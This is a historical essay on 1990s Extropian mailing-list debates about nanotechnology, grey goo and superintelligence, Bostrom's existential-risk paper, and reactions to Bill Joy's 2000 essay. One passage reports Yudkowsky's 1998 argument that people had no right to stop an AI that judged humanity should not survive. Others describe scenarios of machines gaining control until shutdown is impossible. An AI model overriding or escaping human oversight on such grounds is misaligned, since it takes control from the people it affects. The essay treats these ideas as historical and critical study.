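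The public archive starts in 1996 and holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Subscribers included Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, Carl Feynman, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who was then a philosophy student at the London School of Economics.

The list's heavy traffic made it hard to stay on one subject. Hanson (1998) complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea. He invited 34 people to criticise the idea in writing, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and anybody on the list could join the discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998.

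### Nanotechnology as a weapon

In late August 1997 Finney predicted that nanotechnology would produce a band of "war zones". Bostrom thought instead that the first power to master the technology would take over the world before anyone could fight it.

In *Goo prophylaxis*, Feynman (1997) answered that nobody would get so far ahead. Life is already a nanotechnology, he wrote, but its machines are made of protein, which is about as strong and stiff as nylon, while Drexler's would be made of diamond-like material. An assembler must be fairly stiff to build something stiff and precise, so engineers would have to progress from nylon to something like Kevlar, then quartz, sapphire and finally diamond. Each step would take thousands of "genius-years" and yield valuable products. By the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience in fighting weaker ones.

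Bostrom asked why the steps should take so long, when Drexler had already produced some good designs and mainly lacked the tools to build them. Feynman replied that Bostrom had clearly never done any engineering. The simplest known bacterium needs about a million bits of genetic information, and he doubted that an artificial replicator could manage with much less. The first software of that length that he knew of, IBM's OS/360, had taken 5,000 man-years. He argued that simulation would not remove the work, because real conditions always bring surprises. In his own current project, 26% of the code existed only to test the rest, and he still expected bugs. Drexler and Merkle, whom he considered very clever, had worked for years and produced some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts. At that rate, he wrote, a complete assembler would take about a thousand years.

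Feynman also doubted that a leading power would want to exterminate its rivals. He thought nanotechnology would make conquest easier but less rewarding, since anyone who could build nearly everything from common materials would gain little from a neighbour's land, minerals or workers. This argument is weaker than his engineering one, because a government may attack out of fear rather than for profit. If it expects its rival to have the same weapons in a year, it may strike first to remove the threat.

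On 1 September Bostrom distinguished two dangers that people often confused, accidental grey goo and what he called "black goo", replicators designed for war. Drexler's precautions against accidents, such as assemblers that cannot copy themselves, do not protect against an enemy who builds replicators on purpose. Bostrom had also described Drexler's published parts as optimised designs, which would have meant that cruder ones were much easier. Feynman told him that they were more or less the first designs that had not exploded in simulation. "I stand corrected," Bostrom wrote, and he promised to take Feynman's view of the difficulty into account.

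Two days later Bostrom (1997), in a follow-up to *Goo prophylaxis*, proposed four points on which he thought the group had nearly agreed:

- If research continues, somebody will eventually develop nanotechnology.
- A defensive "immune system" of nanomachines works only if it is global.
- Without one, if everybody could make their own nanomachines, all life on Earth would soon be extinct.
- Ethics aside, a leading power would gain by eliminating its competitors or stopping them from arising.

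Hardly anybody agreed with the whole list. Feynman thought several overlapping immune systems would be enough, and that bacteria deep underground might outlast everyone else. He "utterly" rejected the fourth point, and said he had been quiet because of an ear infection, not because Bostrom had persuaded him. Of the first three points, Sandberg accepted only the first without reservation. Curt Adams remarked that his own immune system worked well without being global. Another subscriber argued that everyone making their own machines would be the immune system, and that nobody should want a central one. Someone who signed as "The Low Golden Willow" saw no reason to assume that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was possible.

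The dispute about extinction was over whether the goo needed only a small foothold to cause it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared the contest to a battle between an island and a sea, which the sea wins if both sides have equal technology. Yudkowsky wrote that a personal immune system could therefore kill a few hostile spores but not hold out against a sea of them. On this view defenders must never let the goo build up. Bostrom at one point spoke of protecting at least 99.99% of the Earth. Willow expected most of the planet to have some protection anyway, because living things with nanomachines would spread and take their defences with them. Willow also did not think that mindless goo on a tenth of the surface would be an irreversible disaster. That seems right if the goo is mindless and the defenders can keep improving, but it is much less reassuring against black goo, whose makers can improve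 it too.

Bostrom rewrote his list on 4 September. He now called nanotechnology only "likely", and he replaced the single global immune system with a rule against leaving any sizeable area unprotected, which allowed for several systems side by side. These were real concessions, but he kept the main idea that gaps in the defence could be fatal. A week earlier, Feynman had written "I entirely agree" in response to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time, in which case nanotechnology would mature almost at once. Feynman's case for a slow and fairly safe development of nanotechnology therefore depended on superhuman AI not arriving first.

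### An AI that values human survival

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed that possibility in December 1998. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might know what is good and still not care, just as some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted its designers to give it a strong drive to follow a morality that placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998), who was 19, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that nobody could foresee all the consequences of a fixed value or even define "human" safely. An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Small mistakes in the original values would either cancel out or grow as the AI became more intelligent, and he had no idea where a growing mistake would lead. He therefore wanted an AI that looked for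 correct answers to moral questions instead of following its makers' guesses. He thought people had no right to stop it if it concluded that humanity should not survive, and that guaranteeing it would be kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what people had meant by their moral words, so its designers would not need a perfect definition but would need to make it want to act on those meanings. They could add safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule other rules by a democratic vote. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong, and Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." He would favour human survival even if that were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive", and he didn't think anyone should deliberately engineer their own martyrdom.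 He argued that the universe had room for a few inefficient humans, and that sparing them was insurance in case their lives turned out to matter morally.

Yudkowsky identified the harder problem, since anyone who writes down values for a powerful machine has to worry about what the words will lead it to do. But his solution was worse than Bostrom's, because it worked only if moral questions have correct answers and any sufficiently intelligent mind will act on them. Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt the second assumption, and Yudkowsky's reply relied mostly on hope. Yudkowsky's plan also left out I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile. Neither man changed his position, and Bostrom proposed that they agree to disagree.

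Brown (1998), a subscriber, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could impose lasting constraints on such an AI but, unlike him, opposed building one. He called a self-improving AI "*extremely*" dangerous and suggested a powerful tool instead. The tool would pursue one goal at a time, stop when it had finished, and be unable to study itself or rewrite its own code while running. Yudkowsky doubted that it would be useful without these abilities. He said that EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb, would "collapse in a heap" without those abilities. He added that a designer might build in self-awareness without noticing.

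By March 1999 Brown no longer saw much chance that the Singularity would be bad for people. This was the clearest change of position in these exchanges. He supposed that a superintelligence would move so quickly to technologies beyond nanotechnology that it would not care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it would not care if it would be better off with them.

### "Staring into the Singularity" and the case for haste

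When Brown asked why anyone should build a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." If nuclear war did not kill everyone around 2000, he expected grey goo to do so a few years later. He thought slowing nanotechnology down would only give it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, the company James Von Ehr had started to build assemblers. Brown replied that he had never found grey goo plausible, because even a specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, and Yudkowsky used the same argument as a reason to hurry. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying. Bostrom suggested climbing aboard early and getting "into the driver's seat".

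Yudkowsky had set out his idea of how fast AI could improve in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he first put on the web in 1996. The essay starts from the observation that human researchers double computing speed about every two years. If AIs as able as humans took over the research, they would run twice as fast after two years, so they would finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never total more than four years, by which time the speed would in theory be infinite. The sum is correct, but it applies only if nothing except thinking takes time. Researchers also have to build factories and test chips, and Offutt had already pointed out on sci.nanotech that faster thinking does not speed up testing.

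In April 1999 Yudkowsky founded a separate list for "Singularitarians", who wished to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He announced in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that they would use it to share money, contacts and advice. He said he started it because the Extropians list had too little practical discussion and too many poor messages, and nobody who talked there had the resources to do anything.

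Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Applicants had to send a first message, a reason why he should beg them to join, or details about themselves. The list had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who was interested. When a member posted an article, someone else could respond and the author could answer that response, but then the exchange had to end. Anyone who wanted to continue could take the argument to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality and post it at least a week after the first. Yudkowsky ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, unless it was brief and relevant to an immediate decision. Members needed at least 80% support in a vote before they could speak in the name of Singularitarians.

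The list's members had reached organisation, the third stage of mobilisation, but they organised to speed up the technology. A member who thought the whole project too dangerous would have been off topic. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, discussions on the list led to the Singularity Institute, which set out in 2000 to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's turn towards safety took place mostly on his next list, SL4. The Extropians' political work had a similar aim to their earlier organising. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend new technologies against opponents "ranging from Bill Joy to Greenpeace".

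### The forecasts of 1995

The fifteenth issue of *Extropy*, in 1995, printed "Future Forecasts" by Drexler, More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge, the futurist FM-2030 and the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo. They tried to predict when various events would happen, including indefinite human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids, neither of which exists at the end of 2026.

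Other forecasts on the list have done little better. In January 1999 players of an online forecasting game expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s, but nobody has built a general assembler. Finney, who reported that figure, was more sceptical. He wrote that fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, and he expected nanotechnology and AI to remain distant while something unexpected changed the world, as the internet had. He was right about assemblers but eventually wrong about AI. In the 2002 poll, subscribers' average date for the next breakthrough or upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" was 2017, but the question is too vague to score. Yudkowsky's grey goo forecast was wrong, and the error mattered more than the others because he had used the forecast to justify haste.

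### Newspapers and critics

Outsiders heard much more about the optimism than about the arguments over extinction. Ed Regis attended the institute's first conference in 1994 and wrote a feature on the group for *Wired*, which Hughes says greatly increased its visibility. Yudkowsky later borrowed Regis's word "hubris" to describe the shiny futurism of the Extropians list.

McClellan's story the following March carried the description "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He described the Extropian handshake, which was supposed to end in a leap towards the stars but ran into a low ceiling, and a man who planned to have several bodies, at least one of them female. Nanotechnology appeared as tiny robots that would clean people's arteries. More admitted in general terms that there might be problems, but the article does not mention replicators escaping or machines turning on their makers.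 McClellan took the ideas more seriously than his jokes suggest, and noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing them too. *The Ottawa Citizen* reprinted the piece on 1 April as *Up, up and away*. In June 1999 an editor at *Wired* asked the list for help with an issue on futurism. He wanted to know why people did not yet have longer lives, personal flying machines and teleporting, and when they would get them.

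Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, made the most developed criticism of the group's social outlook. He shared its hopes for technology but objected to combining them with a libertarianism that had no room for compassion. His main evidence was a 1993 interview in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom many Extropians admired, called the social effects of robots largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel also imagined a distant future in which despots sold air by the cubic metre and quoted Extropians to justify letting people die. In the mid-1990s he had suggested on the list that compassion might be an ethical universal. Subscribers replied with some abuse and some impassioned refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussions. He did not pay to stay on the list after his 30-day free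 trial.

More had a partial answer. He had told McClellan that the benefits would reach everyone in the long run, not just a rich few, and had proposed private ownership of the air to make polluters pay. Goertzel thought the first claim plausible but noticed how little attention libertarians gave it. More also revised his principles, replacing "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", and in a commentary of 2000 he wrote that "the demand for freedom without responsibility is an adolescent's demand for license". Hughes also dates the new principles to 2000, but More's text has a 1998 copyright notice, and subscribers were already arguing about the change in August 1999. One called it a "wimp-out". Robert Bradbury replied that he wanted the most effective way of "surviving the singularity", which meant balancing freedom against the risks of a very open society. Fear of catastrophe had given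 at least one Extropian a reason to moderate his politics. None of this addressed Moravec's indifference to whether people survived, the most serious part of Goertzel's charge. Bostrom had come closer to answering it two years earlier, in his dispute with Yudkowsky.

### Bostrom's "Existential Risks"

In March 2002 Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argued that such risks need separate treatment because trial and error cannot work for them. He estimated the chance of an existential disaster to be at least 25%.

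He sorted the risks into four classes:

| Class | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | A fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| Crunches | Humans survive but can never develop into something greater | Exhaustion of resources |
| Shrieks | Posthuman life arises, but in a very narrow and undesirable form | A flawed superintelligence takes control |
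| Whimpers | Posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value | Evolution erodes what people care about |

The last three classes cover futures with survivors. These classes make sense only to a reader who thinks humanity ought to become something more than it is. The definition therefore depends on a transhumanist hope, though someone who rejects that hope can still worry about the bangs.

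Good evidence ties the paper to the list. On 31 August 1997, during the argument with Feynman, Bostrom told subscribers that he was planning a paper on nanotechnology and strategy and would use material from their "fruitful discussions". In December 1998 he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing another, on controlling a superintelligence. The 2002 paper covers both subjects. It puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and treats accidental grey goo as easier to prevent, the distinction he had drawn between black and grey goo. It also says that a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a global immune system. The acknowledgements thank Hanson and Curt Adams, who had disagreed with him in 1997. The journal had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a project of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had helped to found in 1997 or 1998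 for people who thought the Extropians too narrow politically.

Bostrom did not get the basic ideas from the list. Drexler had described dangerous replicators and active shields in 1986, and Bostrom already expected one power to dominate when Feynman first challenged him. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes Bostrom as a wide and obsessive reader who also met other transhumanists in person. The list gave him informed opponents, including an engineer who could tell him that Drexler's designs for parts were first attempts. Feynman did not persuade him, and in 2002 Bostrom still expected a dangerous period in which attackers would have replicators but defenders would not yet have a shield.

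## Bill Joy's essay and its spread online in 2000

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the cover story of the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could drive humanity to extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous work. The essay brought several of the dangers in Bostrom's "Existential Risks" to newspapers and national radio two years before Bostrom's paper was published. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, had helped to develop the programming language Java, and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology.

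### Joy's argument

Joy's argument started from self-replication. A robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine that copies itself can soon become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and runaway copying there was a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network. He warned that the new technologies could do similar damage to the physical world. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview published on 10 April, he added that nobody could call back a deadly replicator after its release.

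He then argued that small groups, or even one person, could cause such a disaster. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Of the new technologies, Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Companies were developing them for profit, so governments could hardly confine the work to a few military laboratories.

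Faster computers would make the design work easier. Joy expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, to keep computers improving for another 30 years at the rate of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He thought computers would be about a million times more powerful by 2030, which is the result of doubling every 18 months for 30 years, or 20 times.

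Joy argued that intelligent machines could displace people even if nobody meant any harm. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and could soon make improved copies of itself. People might lose out in competition with these machines, or come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Some technologists hoped to avoid this by merging with the machines, but Joy doubted the result would still be human.

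Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. The first was to colonise space, but he asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and suspected that the colonists' problems would follow them. The second was to build defences. Joy thought that Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body, and that developing any such shield would be at least as dangerous as the technologies it guarded against. He asserted this more than he argued for it. He did not mention Offutt's 1989 objection on sci.nanotech that nobody could properly test a shield before a real attack, which would have strengthened his case.

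Joy thought the only option left was relinquishment, which meant holding back technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. To detect violations, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. He admitted that inspections would conflict with trade secrets and that people would strongly resist losing privacy and freedom.

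The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Biological weapons also had no commercial market, whereas Joy stressed how much money companies would make from the technologies he feared. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, so he did not want to end genetic engineering, but he never specified which work researchers should give up.

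### Where Joy got his ideas

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for blind people, in the hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he forecast that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. Joy accepted much of the forecast but thought Kurzweil understated the chance of a bad outcome.

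Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil quoted from another writer. The writer argued that machines could gain control without seizing it. People would let them make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society became too complex for anyone to run without them and "turning them off would amount to suicide". If humans did keep control, a small elite would have it and would no longer need anyone else's work. Kurzweil's book revealed on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning in this passage.

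Joy took the idea of competition between robots and humans from *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, but he expected the robots to succeed humanity eventually.

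Joy took the idea of grey goo from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. When he first read the book in the mid-1980s, it left him calm, because abundance seemed to be coming whatever he did. He raised ethical issues in a talk at the Foresight Institute's first conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the chapters on danger. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Hasslacher's news did little to support that forecast, because a molecule that works as a switch is far simpler than a machine that can build a copy of itself.

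Joy got his ideas from books, conferences and private conversations. The clearest trace of the online nanotechnology community in his essay is a note citing a paper by David Forrest on the Foresight Institute's website. Forrest, one of the engineers who later complained to *Scientific American*, had argued that if the law made developers pay for any harm they caused, then in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology, because nobody could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Joy wrote that public discussion of the dangers had been "clearly inadequate". He was right about the wider public, though the Extropians had argued over many of the same dangers at length in 1997.

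### Eleven days in March

The argument about the essay began before most people could read it. The magazine was not due to put it on the web until Tuesday 14 March, but on Sunday 12 March Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, reported in the *Washington Post* that Joy feared "something like extinction" within two generations. At 10:17 that morning, a subscriber called Patrick copied the whole *Post* story to SL4, Yudkowsky's new mailing list. By 11:47 US Central time, someone had told the Extropians that Slashdot was linking to it, so the first Slashdot story, "Bill Joy on Extinction", was online within hours of the newspaper report. Early that evening den Otter, an Extropian, welcomed "a more realistic vision of the future" in the mainstream press.

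On Monday the magazine went on sale and John Markoff covered the essay for the *New York Times*. Markoff (2000) noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him by email that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. That morning Smith (2000) summarized the printed version for the Extropians in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*. Smith had expected "vapid shallow happytalk" from *Wired* and was surprised to find the essay thoughtful and well informed.

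The story appeared in Canada on Tuesday 14 March. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opens almost word for word like a Reuters report that somebody copied to another mailing list, so the two are hardly independent coverage. An Extropian called John wrote, under the heading "Luddites are everywhere!", that it was sad to see such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. In reply, More said that he and Joy were both on a private *Wired* email list, where the writers Charles Platt and Howard Rheingold, among others, had just begun to argue about the piece. He offered to pass on the Extropians' questions and criticisms.

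Wednesday's messages reached people with different interests. Trei (2000) posted *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* from the security company RSA to the cryptography and cypherpunks lists. Cisler (2000) posted *Bill Joy on the threats of technology* to nettime, a moderated list for cultural and political criticism of the internet. Steve Cisler was also on the private *Wired* list and had suggested adding a few "techno-skeptics" to it. In *NPR Interview with Bill Joy*, Clements (2000) pointed the Extropians to a 12-minute interview on American public radio. Two days later, another public radio programme discussed the subject.

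Slashdot returned to the essay on 21 March, now that it could link to the full text. Its post, *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, drew 408 comments. The next day Meade (2000) posted the essay on MetaFilter, a community weblog, under the title *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and six people wrote eight comments.

In these eleven days the lists mostly followed the newspapers. They passed the story along quickly, but the *Post* and the *Times* got it from *Wired* and from telephone interviews with Joy. Much of the attention the essay received was due to Joy's standing. Garreau stressed that the warning came from a man who had invented much of the technology, and he quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". Trei wrote that Joy had "reputation capital to burn". Cisler recommended the essay for Joy's credentials, "not because others have not said the same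 thing".

Many people gave their opinions before reading the essay, or without finishing it. Max More had not yet read it when he offered to pass questions on to Joy, and neither had the subscriber who answered Smith. On Slashdot, which linked to the full text, several people said they had only skimmed it.

### What readers argued

Two overlapping copies of the second Slashdot page preserve about 100 of the 408 comments in full. One copy gives the scores, and about four fifths of the surviving comments scored 2 or more on a scale that went up to 5. The sample therefore favours comments that other readers liked. It is good evidence of which arguments people made, but not of how many people agreed with each. The total of 408 is also a poor measure of how many people discussed Joy's argument. One person, signing as LK, wrote at least eight of the surviving comments, mostly about computer speed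 and chess, and at least eight others were about Joy's text editor, vi, or a mistake about it in the story's introduction.

Many readers accepted that the danger was real. Trei described it as the "possible imminent end of the human species" and asked people to take a serious look. One Slashdot commenter argued that technology gives individuals powers that only governments once had, so eventually one bad or insane person could end everything. Another thought Joy had missed a more ordinary problem. He argued that free markets distribute wealth according to what people can do for one another, and that once AI cost less than keeping a person alive, nobody would hire people. He knew of nothing in the history of economics that made him optimistic about what would follow.

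Others thought that Joy was describing science fiction, or raising one more false alarm. On MetaFilter, Steven Den Beste remembered school drills for a Russian nuclear attack and said he had lost count of the predictions that the human race was about to end. A Slashdot reader had the same impression, and another commenter sharply compared it to ignoring a new sniper because all the earlier ones had missed. The reply is fair, because anyone alive to discuss extinction has survived every previous warning, whatever the odds were.

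The best of the sceptical comments came from plinth on MetaFilter. He wrote that he could make a resistor or a battery at home but not a transistor, because that takes highly specialised equipment. He argued that the barrier would be far higher for nanotechnology, probably higher than for nuclear weapons. Another user, y6y6y6, replied that hackers combine cheap components they could never have made themselves. Plinth answered that this works only if somebody sells the components.

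This exchange exposed the weakest step in Joy's argument. A fast computer can help a person design a replicator but cannot build it, so knowledge alone is enough only after others have built the equipment and made it widely available. Joy made the same leap in his Salon interview, where he said that people with computers a million times as powerful would "have the ability to manufacture whatever they can design". His claim is more plausible for engineered diseases, because living things already copy themselves. Plinth said he would worry about genetic engineering first, and a Slashdot commenter likewise wrote that self-copying robots were nowhere near but that "biological self-replication works just fine".

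People who believed in the danger often denied that a ban could work. Den Otter thought that advanced technologies would probably kill everyone sooner or later, but stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable. A Slashdot reader called everstar pointed out that humanity had never agreed on anything. Ralph Merkle, who had led the Foresight Institute's side of the dispute with *Scientific American*, gave the standard reason in *Valley to Bill Joy*, a *Wired News* report of 5 April (Chaudhry, 2000). He called relinquishment impossible and foolish because other countries might develop the technology.

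The treaties Joy cites show that governments sometimes give up a weapon, but he also wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and can be copied freely, and that "Once they are out, they are out." If so, relinquishment can stop only discoveries that nobody has made yet, and it would have to come before anyone could be sure which discoveries were dangerous.

The objection about liberty was strongest among people who already worried about privacy. Trei called the essay "manna from heaven" for those who wanted tighter control over people, and expected them to cite it against privacy and anonymity. On Slashdot, joneshenry accused Joy of wanting to restrict individual access to information and of inventing "a new class of thought crimes". He pointed out that governments, not lone individuals, had committed the mass killings of the past century.

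Some of joneshenry's details were wrong. He wrote that Joy wanted stronger intellectual property law to prevent misuse, but the essay suggests new protections so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing their secrets. He called Joy's logic unworthy of a man with a doctorate, though Joy mentions in the essay that he never finished one. The record of governments doesn't refute Joy either, because his point was that individuals would soon have powers they had lacked before. But joneshenry was right on his main point. Joy told Salon that something would have to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools, and he floated the idea of secret patents, which he said sounded like Kafka.

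Leaving the planet was a popular proposal, though even its supporters did not think it would save everyone. Den Otter said that space looked like the only escape from nanotechnology, but that it would not help much against AI. A Slashdot reader thought nanotechnology would make space travel cheap by providing materials strong enough for an elevator into orbit, and that humanity could then stop depending on a single planet. The objection was that grey goo might arrive before the colonies did, and that a few thousand settlers would do nothing for the billions still on Earth. Joy had made much the same point.

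Some people did not mind the idea of intelligent machines replacing humanity, which surprised those who assumed that everybody wants humanity to survive. The Extropian who answered Smith on 13 March distinguished such replacement from mindless destruction, which no Extropian would support. Some people, like Moravec, regarded these machines as "mind children" and thought it no more tragic for them to succeed humanity than for children to succeed their parents. On Slashdot, gilroy asked "Who cares?" and said that future AIs would be heirs to Plato and Jefferson as much as anyone alive. ucblockhead, who wrote the only surviving comment with the top score of 5, took a milder view, predicting that people would gradually become something greater through genetics and implants, with no clear line between humans and what came next.

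Joy had already written that the robots "would in no sense be our children", but he gave little reason beyond his own sense of what being human means. Gilroy and Moravec, however, assumed that the machines would share human values. I. J. Good had made his optimism conditional on the machine being docile, and Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a superintelligence might know what is good and not care. If Bostrom was right, the comparison with children fails because the machines might not share human values, regardless of what they are made of.

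The forums differed mainly in what they found alarming. The Extropians were already familiar with these dangers and worried more about people who wanted to stop technology. Smith warned them that an overwhelming and powerful majority of humanity would share Joy's view of human extinction once the issues became better known. Trei, writing for people who built privacy software, thought first of surveillance. Cisler sent nettime a long quotation about corporate profit and global capitalism, subjects the other lists hardly mentioned. Slashdot's readers seem to have been more interested in AI than in nanotechnology, and argued about game-playing programs and whether a transistor is equivalent to a brain cell. MetaFilter's very small discussion was the most practical.

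SL4 responded least to the essay in the surviving messages, though its founder had been writing about superhuman AI for years and its interests were perhaps the most directly relevant of any list's. The only reply to Patrick's message came three weeks later from the chief executive of a technology company, who proposed controlling the danger with the kind of automation his firm was developing. Subscribers may have discussed the essay elsewhere, but on the list they paid little attention to the biggest news story yet about their subject.

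### The Stanford panel

The first large public debate took place at Stanford University on 1 April. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a free symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. A Slashdot post, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, had announced it a week earlier and drawn 326 comments. About 1,000 people competed for space in the auditorium, according to Salon, and Joy's call to limit research was popular with them but not with the other scientists.

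A subscriber who attended told the Extropians that there were two debates, one about timing and one about relinquishment. In the first, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence quickly, while John Holland and John Koza, who both worked on programs that evolve, expected it to take much longer. In the second, Koza gave Joy some support, while Merkle and Moravec opposed Joy, with help from Kurzweil. People's views on timing therefore did not determine their views on policy: Kurzweil and Joy both thought the machines were coming soon but took opposite sides on relinquishment, while Koza thought they were far off and still had some sympathy with Joy.

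The panel was less representative than its size suggests. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reported that none of the speakers seemed to doubt that intelligent machines were possible eventually, and that Hofstadter admitted this was partly because he had invited no serious naysayers. The speakers disagreed instead about dates and dangers. One Extropian who attended thought most of the concepts were not too advanced for the list but were a lot for a public meeting. The day before, More had talked to Hofstadter, and he was soon planning a follow-up symposium of his own.

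### The longer replies

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied that spring in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They argued that Joy and Kurzweil both made the mistake of projecting a technology forward as if society would stand still. People had expected atomic weapons to end civilisation, but governments, campaigners and treaties had so far contained them. Protesters had recently slowed the spread of genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable. Brown and Duguid thought nanotechnology was so far from practical use that nobody could say what it would become, and that robots lacked the social life from which people learn to speak, think and use common sense.

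This is a good argument against Joy's timetable but a weaker one against his proposal. Protest against modified crops is one way a society gives up a technology, and Joy himself had mentioned public unease about these foods. He too wanted treaties and professional codes. Brown and Duguid disagree with him mainly about speed. Society contained nuclear weapons, to the extent that it did, over decades in which only a few governments could use them. If a single person could release a replicator, people might not have decades to respond. Brown and Duguid have to answer that this situation is much further off than Joy thought.

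The Extropians replied with a press release dated 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). It announced replies by More, Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More on the institute's website, under the slogan "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". More said that holding back would shift power into dangerous hands and mean "complicity in the face of entropy and death". He also said that Joy rejected genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and AI entirely. This overstates the essay, which asks people to give up only certain kinds of work, though Joy invited the misreading by never saying which kinds.

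More's point about death is harder to dismiss. If these technologies could cure disease or ageing, people would die because of a delay, and those deaths would be certain, while extinction is not. Joy openly accepted this consequence. According to a news report copied to the Extropians, he told a San Francisco audience in February 2001 that perhaps scientists should stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy might save a child. He said people had walked out when he made this argument before.

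Kurzweil took the dangers Joy described more seriously than most other critics did, and thought both the benefits and the risks were real. In essays replying to Joy, he argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce a ban on whole fields of research, and that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He was willing to accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, meaning narrow rules such as the one in the Foresight Institute's guidelines against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a rule is more workable than Joy's proposal because it bans something an inspector could look for.

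His main evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus, a self-copying program that people had made and released on purpose. Computer networks had survived because programmers responded to each new virus. Joy had addressed the comparison in his essay, writing that copying in a network at worst takes down the network. An antivirus company can still succeed if it takes a few days to stop each new virus, but that delay would be too long when defending the living world.

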